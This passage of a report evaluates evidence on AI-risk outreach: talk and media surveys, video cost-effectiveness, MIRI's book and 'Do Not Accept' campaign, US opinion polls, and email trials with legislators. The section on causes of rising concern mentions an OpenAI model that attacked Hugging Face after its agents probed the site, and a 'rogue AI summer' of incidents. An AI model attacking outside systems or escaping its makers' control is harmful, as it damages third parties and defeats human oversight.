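Attendees may have felt some pressure to report more worry after an hour-long talk meant to worry them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure, which anonymity only partly reduces. Some people may also have left early or skipped the second survey because the talk had put them off. Forty people answered only the first survey. Their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel out the rise among the other 89, so the missing answers probably explain only part of the increase.

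Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper and is the president of MIRI, which cited the survey in its publicity as evidence that the talk "made waves" (MIRI's *Announcing* (2026)). The paper states its limits openly, and nothing suggests that the numbers are wrong. But an organisation has more reason to write up a successful talk than an unsuccessful one, and a single event doesn't show which outcome is typical.

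Suppose 200 people in a city of 100,000 attend such a talk and 120 of them leave more worried. The organisers have learned nothing about the other 99,800, some of whom might find the argument absurd. If more people wanted seats than the hall could hold, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and survey the winners and losers a month later. They would then know how the talk affects people who want to attend, which is all they need to know to decide whether to give more talks.

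A debate in Canada moved its audience slightly the other way. On 22 June 2023 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. The technology blog Global Nerdy reports that their opponents gained 4% by the end. The closing vote failed in the hall, and a commenter on the first post points out that some people may never have voted by email afterwards, so the change could easily be noise. LeCun and Mitchell had as much standing on stage as Bengio and Tegmark, whereas at Harvard the counterarguments came from a moderator and Soares could answer them. In the AI Impacts survey, estimates fell when readers also saw objections,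 which suggests that this difference matters.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, had tested media coverage in a similar way in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and answered again.

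The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. This second measure can overstate how persuasive the items were, because someone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what could destroy humanity, whether or not the video was convincing. Given that, it is surprising that most people did not move AI up.

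The Observatory also classified each person's estimate as showing an effect if it rose and no effect if it fell or stayed the same, so people whom an article reassured were counted as unaffected. In the main AI Impacts survey, the same method would have given a 20% success rate and ignored the 15% who became less worried. The average rise of 6.8 points is more useful because it counts decreases as well as increases. It is about five times the rise in the AI Impacts survey, perhaps because an article or video contains more than a short written argument, or because the two surveys asked different questions.

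The Observatory found that participants' support for military involvement in AI development did not rise after they learned about the danger. For those who fear that warnings encourage a race, this is mildly reassuring about ordinary members of the public. It is little evidence of how defence officials would react, and they are the group Karnofsky worries about most.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rose after every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. The estimated chance of extinction rose most, by 11 points, after an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting down advanced AI development. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, produced one of the smallest rises, about 4 points.

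After an article in *The Economist*, 52% of participants named AI or moved it up their list, compared with around 30% after two items from Fox News. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, since over 80% had some trust in *The Economist* and fewer than two thirds trusted Fox. With only 50 people per item, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The items also differed in almost every other way. One Fox item, for example, was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, a different message from Yudkowsky's essay. To measure the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same text under different logos.

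The participants were not typical of their countries either. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the American public, and that the Observatory had not weighted its results to correct for this. The Observatory found larger effects among women and among people with a bachelor's degree, so the mix of participants could affect the average effect.

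Neither round retested participants after a delay. The Observatory wrote in its first report that about half of such effects tend to last, but it took that from earlier research and did not check it. Comparing separate samples taken months apart cannot replace a retest, because the news also changes people's minds. The share of American participants who named AI before seeing anything rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory plausibly attributed this rise to coverage of ChatGPT, but miscalculated it as 178% instead of 78%.

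### Asking people whether they have changed

In Wilson's pilot study, 100 Americans read a short text on AI risk. After about three minutes, including the reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson did not measure anyone's concern before the reading. The survey asked afterwards, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", and the five possible answers were less concerned, unchanged, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. People are bad at remembering how worried they were a few minutes ago, so many will have inferred an answer from the situation. They had just read something alarming, they were asked whether it had affected them, and three of the five answers were degrees of greater concern. A polite person who felt much the same as before could easily choose "slightly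 more concerned", as 27% did. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

At Harvard, where people stated their views twice, only 33% gave a higher estimate after an hour of argument. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since someone can become more concerned about a danger without thinking it more likely, and the wide answer ranges in the Harvard survey hid small changes. Even so, three minutes of reading is unlikely to have moved more than twice as many people as a whole evening did, so much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked.

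Wilson also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. But this statistic measures how much the study's four texts differed from one another, not the effect of reading any of them compared with reading nothing. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24.

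Wilson calls it a "definitive finding" that short texts can influence concern. The randomised experiments support that claim, but Wilson's data add little to it because there was no control group. Another 50 people could have read about something harmless, such as AI in music production, and answered the same questions. If half of them had also reported more concern, it would be clear how much of the 79% to discount. Recruiting the 80 participants whom Wilson did not know personally cost only $125.71, so a control group would have been cheap.

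### Counting views and dollars

Surveys of this kind cover a few hundred people at most. For campaigns that reach millions, organisers usually report the size of the audience.

Readership figures can overstate how many people an opinion piece persuades. In 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory placed two opinion pieces in Dutch newspapers with a claimed combined readership of 1.2 million. It cited research suggesting that 15–20% of people who read an opinion piece change their minds and that about half of these changes last, and concluded that it seemed to have found an effective way to raise awareness at scale. If all 1.2 million people had read the pieces, those rates would imply 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind. But most newspaper readers skip most articles. If one in 20 read these two, the estimate falls to between 4,500 and 6,000, and even that assumes that people respond to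 AGI as they do to other topics.

The most careful attempt to compare costs concerns YouTube. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, ranked AI safety channels by how much attention they obtained for each dollar. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for estimating what donations achieve.) They used this formula and divided the result by the cost:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

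Where they had no data from the creator, they assumed that people watched 33% of each video. The last three factors are judgements. The audience factor is 1 for an average person and higher for influential people. Fidelity is how well the video conveys its message compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. Alignment, scored from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants to say.

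Good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs about $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans. That is about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as an average person. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video also yields about 8 minutes per dollar.

Much of the channels' advantage comes from the weights. Abramovitch estimated that Miles had drawn 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or about 32 per dollar, four times what YouTube promotion buys. Multiplying by Miles's audience factor of 12 raises this to about 380, nearly fifty times what promotion buys. Abramovitch chose this factor because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first and three people said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. If those three careers are useful, they may well matter more than millions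 of minutes of casual viewing, but three recollections are weak evidence for a factor of 12.

The measured inputs were also uncertain. One creator replied that the ranking had underestimated the viewing time of his short clips tenfold and overstated their cost, and that they should have scored 389 instead of 18. He added that viewers watched only 12% of the length of his most popular podcasts, about a third of what the formula assumed. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the cost estimate, arguing that a creator's unpaid time is also a cost.

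*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, by the same creator, raises a deeper objection. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations released a video that repeatedly urged viewers to email their representatives through the campaign group ControlAI's online tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. A more polished video by ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but the creator believes, after talking to both organisations, that it led to many fewer emails. If the polished video led to fewer than 2,000, its rate was below one per 700 views.

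The emails are better evidence than viewer-minutes because they show that viewers acted, but this is still not a controlled comparison. Siliconversations may have had unusually committed viewers, some of whom may have been worried about AI for years and only needed a convenient tool. In that case, the emails would show that the video mobilised people, but not that it persuaded anyone. That may be enough for a campaign that wants pressure on Congress.

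A video that reaches more people can change fewer minds. Suppose two videos each cost $10,000. One reaches 500,000 people, nearly all of whom already agree or stop paying attention, and changes 500 minds at $20 each. The other reaches 20,000 people and changes 1,000 minds at $10 each. Comparing them by views would favor the first, even though it changes half as many minds. Adding up views across several channels also overstates reach, because many of their viewers subscribe to all of them.

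Reach figures nevertheless influence funding. Mox has advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 video makers by saying that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning their followers about rogue AI. Because these creators reach people who have not chosen to hear about AGI, they would be good subjects for a proper test. A fellowship could randomly choose which creators make their AI videos first, then survey all the creators' followers before the rest begin.

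### MIRI's book and its advertising campaign

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and is probably the best-known piece of outreach on extinction from AI. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that interviews with its authors had received millions of views. MIRI also said that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the issue, and that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking.

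MIRI wrote that it "seems early to confidently assess the book's impact". The sales figures include buyers who already agreed with the book, since MIRI (2026) has said it might never have made the bestseller list without help from MIRI's own community. The comments from members of Congress are more interesting because they are the readers MIRI most wants to reach, but politicians have reasons to be polite to an author they are meeting.

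Nobody has published an evaluation of how the book affected its readers' views. The Harvard survey comes closest, but it measured a live discussion. Researchers could do better without much difficulty by giving the book to a random half of a few hundred volunteers and surveying everyone three months later, including those who never finished it. MIRI appears to see the need for such work. In the same appeal, it said it wanted to hire someone to measure which communications were effective, and it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026.

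Similarly, MIRI reported ticket sales but no audience survey for *The AI Doc*, a documentary it promoted but did not make. It said the film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, earning more than a typical documentary does in its entire run.

MIRI's newest effort is "Do Not Accept", an advertising campaign it launched in November 2026 with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. Its website, *Do not accept*, shows a short film and lists the supposed terms, including that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control and that the technology will very likely kill everyone. It then asks visitors to add their names. The campaign also planned to show the film in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York.

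Critics responded within hours. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the film says superintelligence threatens everything people love without explaining what superintelligence is or why it would do so. As a result, rcc argued, the emotional scenes only convince viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. One reply was that films such as *The Terminator* have made the idea familiar and that many people prefer to hear the arguments after an emotional appeal. Another was that almost any advertising is better than none, because people may take its absence as a sign that nobody really cares.

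All of them were guessing, but a survey could check most of their guesses in a week. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the film, the film with one added sentence of explanation, or an unrelated advertisement, then ask what each group thought AI companies were doing and what should be done about it. By early December 2026, nobody had published such a test or any other evaluation of the campaign.

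A count of signatures won't show how many people signed because of the film, since most signers may be existing supporters who heard about the campaign from friends. But the form also asks for each signer's city or town. If MIRI randomly chose which towns' cinemas showed the film first, it could compare signatures per head in those towns with signatures per head in the towns still waiting. It would then know how many signers the film had brought in and how much each had cost.

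## Opinion polls: how far the public is already worried

By September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI could threaten humanity's survival and that they wanted stricter rules for it. Far fewer seem to consider AI an important political issue, though the only good figure on this is a few months older.

### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found the highest level of concern. In the poll, 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. A larger share, 86%, wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed the idea.

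Two weeks earlier, from 13 to 15 September, the polling firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico*. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

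When Public First asked what should happen next, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll would probably have chosen slowing down if the poll had offered it, so 30% is a better guide to firm support for a halt than 48%. Consistent with this, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that they want to slow development but not stop it.

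The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This poll deserves more weight than the many online polls that rely on volunteers, because NORC recruits its panel by random selection.

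### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and company leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. That June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with the statement. It estimated in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed.

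Rethink Priorities asked whether the risk should be a global priority, while Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned. Quinnipiac's figure is 14 points higher, but because the questions differed, this is not evidence that worry rose between the two polls. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger without wanting governments to rank it beside nuclear war.

Similar questions can get very different answers. In YouGov's latest figures, even among liberals only 61% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 73% of the whole population in Quinnipiac's poll. This may be partly because Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to accept than AI ending the human race.

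Only a repeated question can show a trend, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. There are a few useful series, though. YouGov (2025) has asked several times how concerned Americans are about AI causing the end of the human race. Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's effects on them and on society. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) reports how many Americans name AI when the open question from its media tests asks them for three possible causes of human extinction.

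| Response | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending the human race, all adults | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| The same, liberals only | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| The same, conservatives only | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Worry about AI at least "a fair amount" in daily life | 32% (June 2023) | 44% (early 2025) |
| Name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (December 2022) | 34% (August 2026) |
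| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | about the same (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Concern rose in most of these series, but not steadily. YouGov's six-point increase in the spring of 2025 is only slightly larger than chance would explain, since each poll has a margin of error of about four points. Part of the increase may also have been a return to an earlier level, because more than 40% of both liberals and conservatives were concerned in 2023.

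The figures on daily worry for early 2025 come from Pulse, Rethink Priorities' regular survey, which had about 5,600 respondents in that round. Rethink Priorities found a 57% chance that a randomly chosen American in early 2025 worried more than a randomly chosen American in June 2023, where 50% would mean no change. From the summer of 2024 to early 2025, the figure was 51%, so worry had almost stopped growing. Most adults still said they worried only a little or not at all.

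### Agreeing, remembering and caring

All the September figures came from prompted questions, in which the pollster mentions the danger first. Respondents are therefore thinking about AI when they answer, even if they haven't thought about it all year. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. If two people both put the chance of extinction at 1%, one may honestly say they are very concerned, because extinction would be so bad, while the other may say they are not.

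Open questions show what people think of without prompting. In the Observatory's surveys of 300 Americans, the share who listed AI, robots or computers as a danger was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% by August 2026. The last increase, of ten points, is probably real, since its margin of error is about seven points. The Observatory calls these people "aware" of the risk, but someone may know the arguments about AI well and not list it because they consider three other dangers more likely.

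Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, calls the method rough and says the percentage means little by itself, partly because some participants do not take the questions seriously. The trend is more informative than any single figure if the Observatory has kept recruiting similar participants.

Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. Climate change came first, at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. Only 9% named AI, slightly fewer than named natural disasters. When YouGov showed British people a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI. That share was higher even though people picked fewer items from the list than they wrote down unprompted, which apparently reduced the share for climate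 change. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the risk from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The second explanation would support campaigners' fear of ridicule.

Polls that make people choose from a list can understate their concern about AI, because people have to leave things out. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In all, 55% picked nuclear war, 16% picked AI and 11% picked bees dying out. Two months earlier, 43% had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In the August poll, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% against 12%), but this doesn't show that they feared it more, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared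 with 12% of Republicans.

Getting voters to treat AI as a priority is harder still, since it competes with healthcare, prices and everything else they care about. The best figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue.

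These numbers imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or about one in 13 of those who expected extinction. About 4% of voters put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, or roughly one in 18 of the remaining voters. Rounding makes both ratios imprecise, but people who expected AI to end humanity were apparently little more likely than others to make it a political priority.

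The poll predates the OpenAI incident in July, the public warnings in September and the final months of the 2026 congressional campaign, so AI's salience may have risen since. It is still a reason not to treat a high level of concern as a demand for action. The 2023 survey showed a milder version of the same gap. In that survey, 59% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

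### Two estimates of the same risk

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities gave Americans a set of verbal options for how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and an estimated 66% of the public chose "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead, and the median answer was 15%.

If both results described settled beliefs, at least 16% of the public would have had to think that extinction was not at all likely and give it a chance of 15% or more. The April survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years and the June survey about the period until 2100, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. Many people probably use "not at all likely" for anything they don't expect to happen, and many struggle to express a remote possibility as a number.

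The percentages are also easy to misreport. The mean answer in June was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would have answered zero. A headline saying that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction would be accurate but would mislead readers about what a typical American thinks.

Advocates and AI companies could therefore make the public look alarmed or calm, as suits them, by choosing which question to use, without inventing any data. A poll from either side means little without the exact question. Such polls are most safely used to compare answers to the same question over time or between groups.

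### Why some people disagree

Rethink Priorities followed up its 2023 poll by asking a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their view of the CAIS statement. It then classified the explanations from the 342 who disagreed. An answer could contain more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
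| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough, or lacks feelings or consciousness | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the CAIS statement came partly from the statement itself, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to the comparison. One wrote, roughly, that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Such a person might still support strict rules for AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparisons to other major threats could provoke a backlash, but its data cannot show this because all participants saw the same sentence. An experiment could test it by giving half the participants the statement without the comparison.

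Among people who disagreed, younger ones were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%), often climate change. The comparison was unplanned and the sample was small, so the finding needs replication.

People who said AI was not a threat yet often seemed to think this settled the matter. One respondent said they could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. The second answer illustrates forecasters' concern about warnings that seem premature. A message for such people would have to explain why anyone should prepare before the danger arrives, for instance because safety research takes time.

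Some of the other objections rested on factual claims that a speaker can address, such as the claim that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do or that it couldn't do harm without a body. But these may not be people's real reasons. Someone who dislikes alarming predictions may give the first objection that comes to mind, then find another when somebody answers it. To test this, researchers would have to answer the objection for a random half of the people who raise it and see whether they change their view of the statement.

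### What caused the rise

September's polls followed an unusual series of warnings from inside the industry. As Landymore recounts, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Public First began polling for *Politico* within days.

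The warnings could well have influenced people. About half of the *Politico* respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. That is a fairly good reception, given that 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

But much of the rise came earlier. The Observatory's figure had reached 34% by the end of August, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes growing concern in a survey from June. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life hardly changed between March and September, a period that includes both the July incident and the warnings. People may have become more worried about extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life, but the stable answers are at least a reason to doubt that public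 opinion changed dramatically in September.

Better AI is another possible cause. Someone who dismissed the danger in 2023 because Siri could not take dictation has less reason to do so now. But greater capability does not seem to be enough on its own, because Pulse found almost no increase in worry between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, although AI kept improving. People may become more worried only when they notice the improvement, for example when a new tool changes their work.

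The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the heavily covered "rogue AI summer" of 2026 both contributed to the latest increase it recorded. The obvious example from that summer is the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. The Observatory's explanation is plausible, but most participants in Engagious' focus groups that August had not heard of the attack, though news of it may have reached more people later. In the same week as the *Politico* poll, The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face two months before the attack, so even in September people were hearing about incidents and insiders' warnings at the same time.

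The evidence from 2025 counts against the idea that fear of losing work makes people more hostile to AI in general, including on questions about extinction. Concern about the end of the human race rose that spring, but in June YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, the same as in July 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% to 31% in ten months. Fear of job losses may matter more in the latest increase, because Pew reports rising worry about them in 2026, and in March of that year Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

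These explanations don't account for the difference between liberals and conservatives. Smarter models, incidents and layoffs affect both, yet since 2023 concern about AI ending humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. President Trump has dismissed the danger and opposed a slowdown, which may have reassured conservatives, alarmed liberals or both. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026) also reported a partisan gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. Most supporters of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, so the issue is not yet as divisive as climate change, but the trend is a bad sign for campaigners who hope to avoid partisan division.

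A trend in polling doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Suppose 50% of people are concerned in June and 60% in October, with an incident in July and a warning in September. The incident might have added eight points and the warning two, or the other way round. Or perhaps neither would have had any effect alone, and the warning persuaded people only because they had recently heard about the incident. All three explanations fit the two polls. A poll in August would help to separate the first, which implies a result of 58%, from the other two, but those imply 52% and 50%, which a poll could hardly tell apart.

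The causes also produce one another. More capable AI makes serious incidents possible, incidents give insiders a reason to speak out, and their statements lead journalists to cover more incidents. Treating these causes as independent and assigning each a separate share of the effect would therefore be wrong.

Organisations that do outreach have the same difficulty telling from polls whether their work changed opinion. The Observatory's figure rose from 15% to 24% between April 2024 and December 2025, a period that includes the release of MIRI's book. The book may have contributed, but so may 20 months of news about AI. If the figure had stayed at 15%, that would not have shown that the book failed either, since worry might have fallen without it.

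Pollsters could still narrow down the explanations. If a large survey is already under way when someone unexpectedly issues a warning, researchers can compare people who answered just before the warning with those who answered just after. Rethink Priorities could also repeat its question about why people disagree. Better AI and real incidents would become more likely explanations if fewer people said that AI was "not yet" a threat or would stay under control, while just as many named other priorities.

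### What more outreach could add

Since 86% of respondents already favour independent safety standards and 9% oppose them, a campaign that only seeks more agreement has little to gain. A politician who ignores that majority would probably also ignore a slightly larger one.

There is much more room to increase salience. In figures from *The Argument*, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, as do about one in 13 of those who think AI will probably cause extinction. If a campaign convinced another 3% of voters that AI will probably cause extinction, and they prioritised AI at the same rate as those who already think so, the 6% would rise to about 6.2%. If the campaign instead reached voters who already expect extinction but don't prioritise it, and one in ten of them changed priorities, the share would rise to 8.5%.

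The second campaign may be much harder to run. In experiments by Coleman and colleagues, information about extinction risk barely changed what people wanted society to put first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes raising salience through everyday concerns such as jobs, though its message test did not measure salience. In a discussion of *The Argument*'s poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to raise it. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If AI follows that pattern, campaigners may achieve little visible change before a crisis, and their most useful work may be ensuring that people then ask for a policy that would help.

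Much of that work remains, because people who say they are worried do not all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% might be satisfied with a law against misuse that did nothing about loss of control. Their support may also weaken once opponents describe the drawbacks. About half of the AP-NORC respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

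Some people already feel both worried and powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he expected self-driving trucks to take his job. He brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview is weak evidence, but his remark resembles what Seismic heard in its focus groups. Health researchers would expect a believable way to help to do more for someone like Theusch than another warning.

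Organisations that want a halt have more persuading to do than those that want safety standards. The most promising audience for a halt campaign is the 47% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down, because they already accept that the current pace is a problem. The campaign would still need to explain why building the same systems a few years later would not be safe enough.

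## Trials and surveys with lawmakers and AI researchers

Persuading a few hundred people who write laws or build AI systems may achieve more than persuading a million voters. But most experiments on AI warnings recruited Americans who answer online surveys for pay. Senators and machine-learning researchers may react quite differently, because their careers depend partly on what they say about AI and many other people are trying to change their minds.

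Lawmakers are also too few for an ordinary survey experiment. A study needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, and the US Congress has 535 members. If all of them took part, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be about 0.24 SD. If one in ten took part, it would be about 0.77 SD, far more than a short message usually achieves. An aide may also answer in the lawmaker's place. Lawmakers talk to each other too, so a briefing can reach colleagues in the control group, which makes the briefing look less effective than it was.

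There are more AI researchers than lawmakers, but most of them don't respond to surveys. Good evidence on either group therefore tends to come from state and local officials, or from outcomes that can be measured without a survey.

### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a large field experiment with American state legislatures. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar that December.

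Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some offices got a story, some got neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

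Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control email. The researchers had expected expertise to be more effective on a technical subject, so they were surprised that stories were as effective.

Both figures are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many control offices engaged. If 5% did, engagement would be 6.4% with expert information and 6.7% with a story, or one or two extra offices for every hundred emails. That could still be worthwhile, since emails cost almost nothing. With about 2,400 offices per group, the 0.3-point gap between the two approaches would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is as large as the effect of the expert information. On those assumptions, "just as effective"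 would mean only that the experiment found no clear difference between the approaches, and one could still be more effective than the other.

Schiff and Schiff report that the ethics emails attracted as much engagement as the competition emails, regardless of party. So advocates who share Karnofsky's fear that talk of competition encourages a race apparently don't need to mention China to get a legislator's attention.

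Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislators who most need information often work in places with the least capacity to take it in.

The experiment measured attention, which doesn't show that a legislator changed an opinion, sponsored a bill or voted differently. An aide can click on a link out of curiosity. The emails dealt with competition and ethics, so the results are weak evidence of how legislators would respond to a warning about extinction. Schiff and Schiff sent them a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI probably had to compete with fewer others for a legislator's attention.

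Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators about substance use rather than AI. Legislators clicked on a linked fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Legislators opened the email, replied to it and clicked on the fact sheet less often when it told someone else's story.

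This result seems to conflict with the success of the story about Robert Williams, but the control emails differed. Penn State researchers compared a story plus information with the information alone, while Schiff and Schiff compared a story with a description of a think tank, which is easier to beat. Nobody can tell a personal story about an AI takeover, but a researcher could explain why they left an AI company or began to work on safety. An email trial could test whether that attracts more interest than a summary of the risks.

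### What officials already think

Local officials' views changed considerably before most advocates had reached them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

| Response | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
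| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

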